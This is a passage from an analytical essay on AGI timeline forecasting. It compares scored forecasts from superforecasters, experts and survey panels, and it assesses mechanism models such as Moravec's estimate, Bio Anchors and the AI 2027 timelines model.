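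By November 2026 Lifland had changed his view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. If they are right, the model's unadjusted dates were closer than Lifland's adjusted ones both times. This is only a forecast, but it shows why "unknown mistakes" is a weak reason to choose a later date without evidence that the mistakes make the model's dates too early rather than too late.

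Kokotajlo worked on the same 2025 model and followed his own advice about language. He called the model "gearsy", meaning that it describes how the parts work, and said he disliked the term "inside-viewy". The model's dates were later than his intuition suggested. He mostly went with the model but gave some weight to his intuition, which he thought had served him well over the previous decade. He chose that weight by feel, but readers could at least see which two estimates he was combining.

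Alexander combined his evidence more loosely in *My AI Opinions*. His median is 2034, and he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. He bases the early part of this timeline mostly on trends, especially the growing length of the tasks AI systems can complete. He leaves 25% for dates after 2045, partly in deference to people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, but also because he may be fundamentally wrong about everything and because he gives some weight to the idea that nothing dramatic ever happens. He sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons".

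In Kokotajlo's terms, most of this is deference and distrust of strange claims. His comparison with the spread of personal computers does use a real past case, but he doesn't call it an outside view.

Leaving room for being wrong is sensible, but readers can't tell how Alexander arrived at 25%. To take invented numbers, if a model gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2045, and he put 80% weight on it and the rest on a fallback estimate of 15%, he would get a 75% chance of AGI by that date, leaving 25%. He would get the same answer from a model that gave 95% if he put 75% weight on it. If readers had the separate figures, those with more faith in the trends could give the model more weight, and those who had already counted Narayanan and Kapoor's opinion could take it out of the fallback to avoid counting it twice.

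## What scored forecasts of AI progress show

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes without it. Forecasts of measures of progress, such as test scores and company revenue, can be scored much sooner. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2021, and enough can now be scored to compare the accuracy of superforecasters, AI experts and other people.

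### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters, known for their accuracy on short-run questions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They worked in teams over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

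By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
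| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off in all four cases. But these are not four separate pieces of evidence for the experts, because language models improved faster than most people expected, and that alone could explain all four results. The results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters' if they were independent, but only two to four times as likely if they reflect a single surprise.

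The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

Specialists in both fields expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Enthusiasm for one's own field would explain both results. Someone who trusted the specialists in 2022 would have needed another reason to expect them to be right about AI in particular.

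Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula. Tetlock had found much the same with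 his political experts.

### Whether the superforecasters were taking an outside view

The superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold is not clearly a failure of the outside view, though some participants did take that view of AI. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the teams' written arguments about AGI with the institute, quotes a team divided between people who projected from very recent trends and others who took "the long view". The second group pointed out that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions in that time had underestimated the difficulties.

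Other participants expected AGI late for reasons specific to AI. They thought deep learning, the method behind current systems, would need a fundamental breakthrough before it could produce AGI. Some arguments for early dates relied on deferring to others, such as Ajeya Cotra or the forecasting site Metaculus. Superforecasters earn the name by being accurate, not by using reference classes, so their poor result on AI is evidence about a group that used a mixture of methods.

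It is just as hard to say which side the trend formula's success supports. Kokotajlo found that people have called trend extrapolation both an outside view and an inside view. If it counts as an outside view, then an outside view did better than most of the participants. If only forecasts based on reference classes count as outside views, the published scores include no direct test of an outside view. A formula can also do well over 38 questions by being right about nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices, so the trend formula's overall score doesn't show that it would have predicted the four AI results.

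Short-run accuracy didn't show whose long-run forecasts to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. Its correlations with estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

Some of those long-run forecasts were about AGI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and domain experts, of whom only five answered, gave 9%. Another question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour test of imitating a human, answer questions across many fields, solve the kind of programming problems used in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the median of the nine domain experts who answered was 2046.

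Even the same group's forecasts could change a lot with the question. About 30 superforecasters gave a median probability of 20.5% that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, even though that deadline was twenty years later. The survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world about as much, and it offered no reward for accuracy.

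A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gave several reasons for putting little weight on the superforecasters' dates. The superforecasters had made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, seemed not to know much about AI, had a record in near-term political events, and had been badly wrong about computing power. Their misses on AI are the best of these reasons, because they concern the subject in question and are all in the same direction. Overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer the experts.

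### Two forecasts of Olympiad gold

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made public forecasts about the Olympiad before the tournament began. In November 2021 they were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, and wanted to find a question they disagreed on that would be resolved soon. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025. Christiano's final estimate, recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, was 8%. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

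In July 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky had been closer on the main question. Both models failed on the hardest problem, and solving it was the outcome Christiano had thought least likely.

Christiano had started lower, at under 4% for the end of 2025. He then went through ten past papers and judged that a very impressive machine might manage two of them, that four would be tough but possible, and that four were probably out of reach. He raised his estimate after also noticing how often a contestant could win gold by solving only four problems. He used the past papers to work out how hard the task was, not as a record of how often machines had won gold, which was never.

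Yudkowsky hadn't studied the papers. He suspected that automated theorem-proving was held up by a missing idea, and he doubted that anyone could reliably rule out an advance more than about two years ahead. The success of language models supports his wide uncertainty more clearly than his guess that an idea was missing.

Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance, Christiano 8% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.71, 0.85 and 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would have scored 0.25. But that person would also have given 50% to hundreds of other advances that didn't happen, so one question can't show that high estimates are a good policy.

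Christiano had decided beforehand that if AI won gold, Yudkowsky should get one bit of credit for having thought it twice as likely as Christiano had. Taken literally, that would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's way of thinking. A reader thought this was far too much, given how little time either of them had spent on the question, and suggested increasing the odds by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed. He had also said that gold would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI would arrive sooner, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he would change his views less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

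He also wrote that the result would show little about trend extrapolation, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The Olympiad is therefore a useful example of forecasting without a trend, and forecasters seem able to do little in that situation.

Luck also played a part. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that the five problems AI solved happened to be no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the exam had included one more hard problem, the same systems could have missed gold, and the 2.3% forecast would have looked like good judgement.

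### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey asking people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 participants through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were already interested in AI. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

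Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
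| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is a much better record than the tournament's, but the forecasters only had to look a year ahead, and results from OpenAI's o3 model helped them a lot. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% while the survey was open. Forecasts made before its release were too low, and those made afterwards were slightly too high.

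Detailed reasoning about the benchmarks sometimes did worse than the crowd. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote up the results had expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50%, and had thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level and it seemed that models should be able to solve most of those. But the difficulty levels were a poor guide to what models could do. On Cybench, some participants argued that the tasks were very hard, or that laboratories would hide high scores because such scores would suggest dangerous hacking skills. The researcher thought these participants had paid too little attention to the existing trend.

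Extrapolation failed for revenue, though. Many participants assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. They also started from an outdated figure, as the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times. People who were unusually optimistic about AI therefore still underestimated its sales by almost half.

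About a third of participants also gave usable ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-Bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average over all seven questions was about 77%, close to the 80% expected. The students who missed their 99% dates were far more overconfident. But the participants who gave usable ranges may have been more careful than the rest.

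People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better on the AI research benchmarks, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that many people with late timelines doubt that high benchmark scores mean AGI is close, rather than expecting scores to rise slowly. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize who argues that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmarks measure, so more years of accurate benchmark forecasts might not settle it.

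### Todd's comparison of forecasters

By October 2026 there was another year of results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd also concluded that he had been too cautious himself in March 2025, when he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and many readers accused him of believing company hype.

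Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also surveys the public and superforecasters who had ranked in the top 2% in geopolitical tournaments. Todd joined in August 2025 and calls his own forecasts rushed. He judged company leaders by their public statements.

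| Measure | Other forecasts | Todd's forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by the end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
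| Yearly revenue rate of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task lengths come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and refer to how long the tasks take human experts. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked likely in October, and only his revenue forecast might have been too optimistic.

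On FrontierMath, the interested volunteers in the AI Digest survey seem to have forecast more accurately than both Todd and the formal panel, though the questions may not have measured the benchmark in quite the same way. Months before Todd joined the panel, the volunteers gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Todd later predicted 32% for the end of 2026. Choosing people who already expected rapid progress made the survey more accurate here, as it would whenever progress is rapid.

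The same caution applies to the company leaders. Todd says that a reader who had taken their predictions for the next six months and expected them to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is impressive for people with an obvious financial reason to exaggerate. By that rule, a leader's claim that AGI is three years away would mean three to nine years. But the rule fits 18 months of fast progress, and nobody has tested it on anything as distant or as hard to define as AGI. The experts' forecasts for carbon capture would have needed a much larger correction.

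AI advanced faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the advance. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

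Todd traced his errors to how he had used trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to the earlier rate. He often forecast a figure halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He had also misinterpreted benchmark scores. On the curve he now uses, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

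This can change a forecast greatly. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Adding two points a year gives 12% four years later, while doubling every year gives 64%. Both continue the trend, so the forecaster faces a version of the reference class problem. A wrong choice here is easier to correct than a wrong choice between farming and prophecy as reference classes, because new scores arrive every few months. Todd had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

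Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. This is what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account. AI revenue fits their account less well, because it has grown faster than even many enthusiasts predicted.

### The expert panel's date for AGI

The same panel has also forecast AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave of its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

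That definition is demanding. An AI that could replace the best AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027, might still not meet it because it can't do the work of some other profession or costs too much.

The question also had two parts. Panellists first gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happened. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

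The 2050 figure therefore leaves out the possibility that the panel never agrees this century. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes the forecast sound earlier than it was.

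Asking when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists lets the organisers settle the question by holding a vote. But AGI could exist for some time before most of the panel accepted it, or the panel could be persuaded too early. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2035, followed by a long argument about whether it had arrived, might reasonably answer 2040.

An earlier question caused a more serious problem. It asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, but the institute's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different. Someone could be sure that progress won't be rapid and still expect 20% of the panel to say that it was. After readers raised the problem, the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing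 LEAP*. The AGI question avoided this mistake because it asked for the probability of a majority.

Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. In the 2022 tournament, their median for advanced AI was 14 years later than the domain experts'. The two surveys used different people and definitions, so they don't measure the change exactly, but they suggest that superforecasters have become much less cautious about AI relative to experts.

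Superforecasters also raised their average forecast the most on a question that the panel answered twice. In mid-2025 and again in wave 8, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The question was about AI's importance, so the answers don't show how far anyone moved their date for AGI.

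One of the wave's shorter-term forecasts had nearly come true before the survey ended. Experts expected the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Experts expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. If AI reaches Todd's six hours by the end of 2026, both dates will probably be too late.

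That is some reason to expect the panel's AGI date to move earlier too. 2050 could still be right, because AI could handle long software tasks soon and still take decades to outperform most professionals in every office job. But panellists whose late dates depended on slow progress in software should already be revising them.

The next two waves didn't produce a new date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes wave 9, which was about risks. Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was mostly about benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid up to 2030, compared with about 2% a year recently. The median expert also gave a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Even at 10% growth, an economy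 would double about every seven years, whereas in Hanson's next growth mode it would double within weeks.

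## How well models of mechanism have predicted AI progress

Since at least the 1980s, people have used the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive, so mechanism models now have a track record. Most of them assume that AI will arrive roughly when computers can do enough calculation for it, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the amount needed.

### Moravec's estimate

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He worked out how much calculation the retina does, because scientists understood it better than the rest of the brain, and scaled the figure up to the whole brain. He then extended a graph of computing power to predict that the best supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, according to Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

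That was an excellent forecast about computers. It is less clear whether Moravec also made a bad forecast about AI. In the dialogue, an imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010, and Yudkowsky treats the failure as the first case of what his subtitle calls "the trick that never works". Readers who checked the book thought this was unfair. Moravec had written that a humanlike computer would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. He also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", or 2028, but the readers disagreed about whether he meant intelligent machines or only affordable hardware.

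Moravec's prediction failed long ago if it was for 2010, but if it was for 2028, it is still open and close to what some of the best-informed forecasters now expect. He seems to have regarded fast enough hardware as a precondition for AI, but didn't say how long people would then need to make use of it. This makes his forecast hard to score, and therefore weak evidence for his method.

Yudkowsky says the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. His main objection to Moravec's forecast, which doesn't depend on the date it gave, is that Moravec had a good graph of computing power but almost no information about the other two. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.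 Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the present minimum.

### Platt's law

The writer Charles Platt observed that people tend to forecast strong AI thirty years away, whenever they make the forecast, a pattern Yudkowsky calls Platt's law. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", perhaps as a joking reference to Platt. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report for Open Philanthropy gave a median of about 2050, which was also thirty years away.

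Yudkowsky thinks people predict AGI in thirty years because it sounds reasonable, and that they can always get that answer from a model with enough adjustable inputs. Past predictions offer suggestive evidence. A reader of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* looked at a collection of them and found that those made since 1994 put AGI a median of about 35 years away. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, the most common predictions were 16 to 25 years, so "a few decades" describes the habit better than exactly thirty years.

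Forecasting AGI in thirty years doesn't show that a model is bad, since the forecast could be correct. A better test is whether the predicted date stays the same as time passes. Under Platt's law, the predicted wait stays at thirty years, so Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 should have become 2052 by 2022. Her median had moved to 2040 by then, reducing the wait to eighteen years.

### How Bio Anchors works

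Bio Anchors improves on Moravec by estimating how much calculation it would take to train an AI, which is much more than it takes to run one. The method has four steps.

1. *Estimate the calculation AGI needs.* Cotra took several guesses, or anchors, from biology. A low one is the calculation a human brain does while growing up, and a very high one is the calculation done by all the brains in evolutionary history. Others are for training an artificial neural network about as powerful as the brain.
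2. *Weight the guesses.* More plausible anchors get more weight, and the result is a probability distribution over the amount of calculation needed.
3. *Project the supply.* In 2020 the most advanced model, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra estimated how fast spending would grow, how fast chips would get cheaper and how fast better algorithms would reduce the calculation needed for a given result. Multiplying these gives the growth of effective computing power.
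4. *Find where they meet.* For each possible requirement, the model finds the year in which developers could afford it. The spread of requirements then becomes a timeline.

The neural network anchors vary enormously with the time horizon, which is how long the AI has to act before it can tell whether it did well. Yudkowsky's dialogue mentions a network that does 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 10¹³ training updates. If each update takes one second of activity, training needs about 10²⁹ operations. If it takes an hour, training needs nearly 4 × 10³², and if it takes a year, about 3 × 10³⁶, which is more than ten million times the one-second figure.

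Kokotajlo reported that Cotra gave about a 50% chance that 10³⁵ operations would be enough with 2020 algorithms. This is twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used.

### The argument over the method

Yudkowsky thought the biological figures were irrelevant, however carefully Cotra combined them. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He thought they would also use computation in completely different ways, so we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs.

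Yudkowsky also thought the error would be to overestimate the computation needed. Researchers look for ways to reach the next milestone with less computation, and thirty years is long enough to find several. In 2006, rerunning evolution on a computer might have been the only way to build AGI that someone could describe. By 2020, people could describe training a large network instead, which would take far less computation. Yudkowsky expected further changes of this kind before 2050.

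The report allowed for progress by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that, at this rate, algorithms would have become only about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using 2006 methods and fifty times the computing power should then have been able to match any AI of 2021. He found this absurd because 2006 methods couldn't make good use of that much computing power.

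Cotra replied that her estimate assumed a large team of good researchers in the earlier year, with an almost unlimited budget and two to five years to work on the problem. Such a team could invent new methods, not just run old programs on bigger computers. This definition is sensible, but it makes the estimate very hard to check, since nobody gave such a team unlimited computing power in 2006.

Chess allows a more direct test. Paul Christiano commissioned experiments that ran old and new chess programs on different amounts of computing power. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have given a larger gain, a factor of well over a thousand. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs hardly improved with extra computing power. The measured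 rate of progress in algorithms therefore depends heavily on how difficult the task is.

Other replies defended the emphasis on hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting, pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so a model of AI progress should deal mainly with computing power. Kokotajlo accepted that the biological anchors might be poor. He replaced them in Cotra's model with his own probabilities for how much computation AGI would take, and got earlier dates.

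Kokotajlo's work shows that one can use the model's structure without accepting its 2050 forecast. This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who doubted that anyone had enough information to choose the model's probabilities. But Yudkowsky's position had a similar problem, because he argued both that we could learn almost nothing from the report about when AGI would arrive and that its date was too late. He had an imaginary opponent raise this objection, admitted that it had some merit, and said that his belief in earlier dates came from his own model.

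### What went wrong with 2050

By 2026, most people in the debate thought a forecast of 2050 was too late. In his *Astral Codex Ten* post-mortem, Scott Alexander describes John Crox's 2025 review of a related model, which the researcher Tom Davidson had published in 2023. Davidson added to Cotra's approach the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared both models' inputs with data from 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years.

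Cotra and Davidson were close on how quickly companies would increase spending and chips would get cheaper. But they assumed that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, and according to Astral Codex Ten it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved 3-fold a year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold. Companies also lengthened their training runs, which neither model included.

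If effective computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, so small differences in *g* matter a great deal.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| With only raw computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| With only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
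| With both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Starting from 2020, this simple division gives 2042 with the original inputs and 2032 with the corrected ones. Cotra's full model also assumes that spending growth eventually slows, which makes her date later, and Davidson's includes feedback from AI to AI research, which makes his earlier. When Crox put the corrected inputs into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

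Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on a study of programs that recognise objects in pictures, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate, partly because researchers could aim directly at that narrow task and couldn't yet aim directly at AGI. With the study's rate, the wait in the table would have been 18 years. Her adjustment looked cautious but made the forecast worse. Even the study's rate was too low, because matching an old program is easier than improving the best AI. The chess experiments had shown the same pattern.

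Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and asked how far readers should trust her figure for algorithmic progress, though his main complaint was about hardware. With two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as this one instead of ranges. According to Astral Codex Ten, the original model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by what is now a typical median date.

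Alexander's diagnosis may be too simple. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that when Cotra shortened her own timeline, she listed about five changes to the model, and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress. Several different corrections can lead to the same earlier date. The corrected date of 2030 is also still a forecast, and its agreement with current opinion doesn't show that the model is now right.

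Alexander also argues that the choice of biological anchor matters little, since the high and low anchors roughly cancel out and using only the most plausible one would hardly change the median. But that depends on having a good middle value. Covering the difference between a one-second horizon and a one-year horizon takes about 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 7 years at 10.7-fold. A forecaster who relied on only one end of the range would have been wrong by about as much as Cotra was.

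Bio Anchors has still held up better than some of the objections to it. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing power, as Bio Anchors assumed. Yudkowsky had suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop producing large gains not far beyond GPT-3, and he expected a new approach to overtake it if AGI took several decades. Alexander sees no such shift so far. But Yudkowsky's argument for AGI before 2050 didn't require one, because he thought either the current approach would succeed early or people would find a better one. The report's forecast was probably too late, as he argued, though he did not predict the reason.

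Open Philanthropy's outside-view prior gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2060. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, the organisation's mechanism model, despite its flaws, will have been much closer than that prior.

Todd's forecast from March 2025 erred in a similar way to Cotra's. He named four drivers of AI progress, such as training models by reward and giving them more computing power when they answer, and expected all four to keep working through 2028. In October 2026, Todd found that they had kept working so far, but that he had underestimated how far they would take AI by the end of 2026. Both forecasters identified the causes of progress better than they estimated its speed, which a timeline depends on.

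### From a story to a model

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is best known as a story in which AI takes over all coding work early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that separate numerical forecasts accompany the story. In that interview, Lifland gave the story's guess about the AIs' goals only a 10% or 20% chance of being right, since any single detail is unlikely to be correct.

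The project's timelines models are based on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, called time horizons. The forecaster extends the growth in task length to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding. In the models, progress then speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

No one knows how long the required time horizon should be. Lifland set it at 125 years of human work. In the comments on a post by the AI Futures Project, a physicist argued that ten years was already more software work than one person does in a career, and that one month might be enough. If horizons double every five months, getting from one month to 125 years takes about four and a half years, so two people who agree about every measurement so far could still make forecasts that far apart.

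### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* models. One of the blogger's main objections was to the assumption that horizons might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The blogger argued that the project had done too little to justify this curve and that the curve fitted past measurements badly.

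The table compares steady doubling with doublings that each take 10% less time than the last. The first doubling is assumed to take five months in both cases.

| Growth in task length | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 50 months | 33 months |
| A millionfold | 100 months | 44 months |
| A trillionfold | 200 months | 49 months |
| Without limit | Never | 50 months |

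On the accelerating curve, multiplying the required length by another million delays the forecast date by only about five months. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and how long the first doubling takes, and little on the measured ability of present AI.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that they added up to a bad model. Kokotajlo has defended the curve with a hypothetical case in which AI is better than people at short tasks, but people gain more from extra time. An AI starts ten points ahead, and a person gains two points an hour. If the AI gains one point an hour, the person catches up after 10 hours. If it gains 1.5 points, the person takes 20 hours, and at 1.9 points, 100 hours. Once the AI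 gains two points an hour, the person never catches up, so steady improvement in the AI has produced a horizon that grows without limit.

The physicist replied that performance levels off over long periods for both people and machines. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were a simplification but said the result holds with curved ones. He also accepted that it was reasonable to assume steady doubling with a lower requirement for full automation, and users can choose this option in the project's later model.

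His argument gives a good reason to expect the trend to steepen at some point, but it doesn't show when, and the date of AGI depends on that timing. Yudkowsky accepted the same limit for his weak inside view, although the *AI 2027* model later produced a date.

### How the dates moved

*AI 2027* describes a faster timeline than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts, but many readers took its title to be the project's central forecast. Kokotajlo later told a reader that when it came out, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

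In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old model had (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). An important reason was that the project now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was late 2029. One reader told the project that a four-year delay looked so drastic that it made the forecasts harder to trust.

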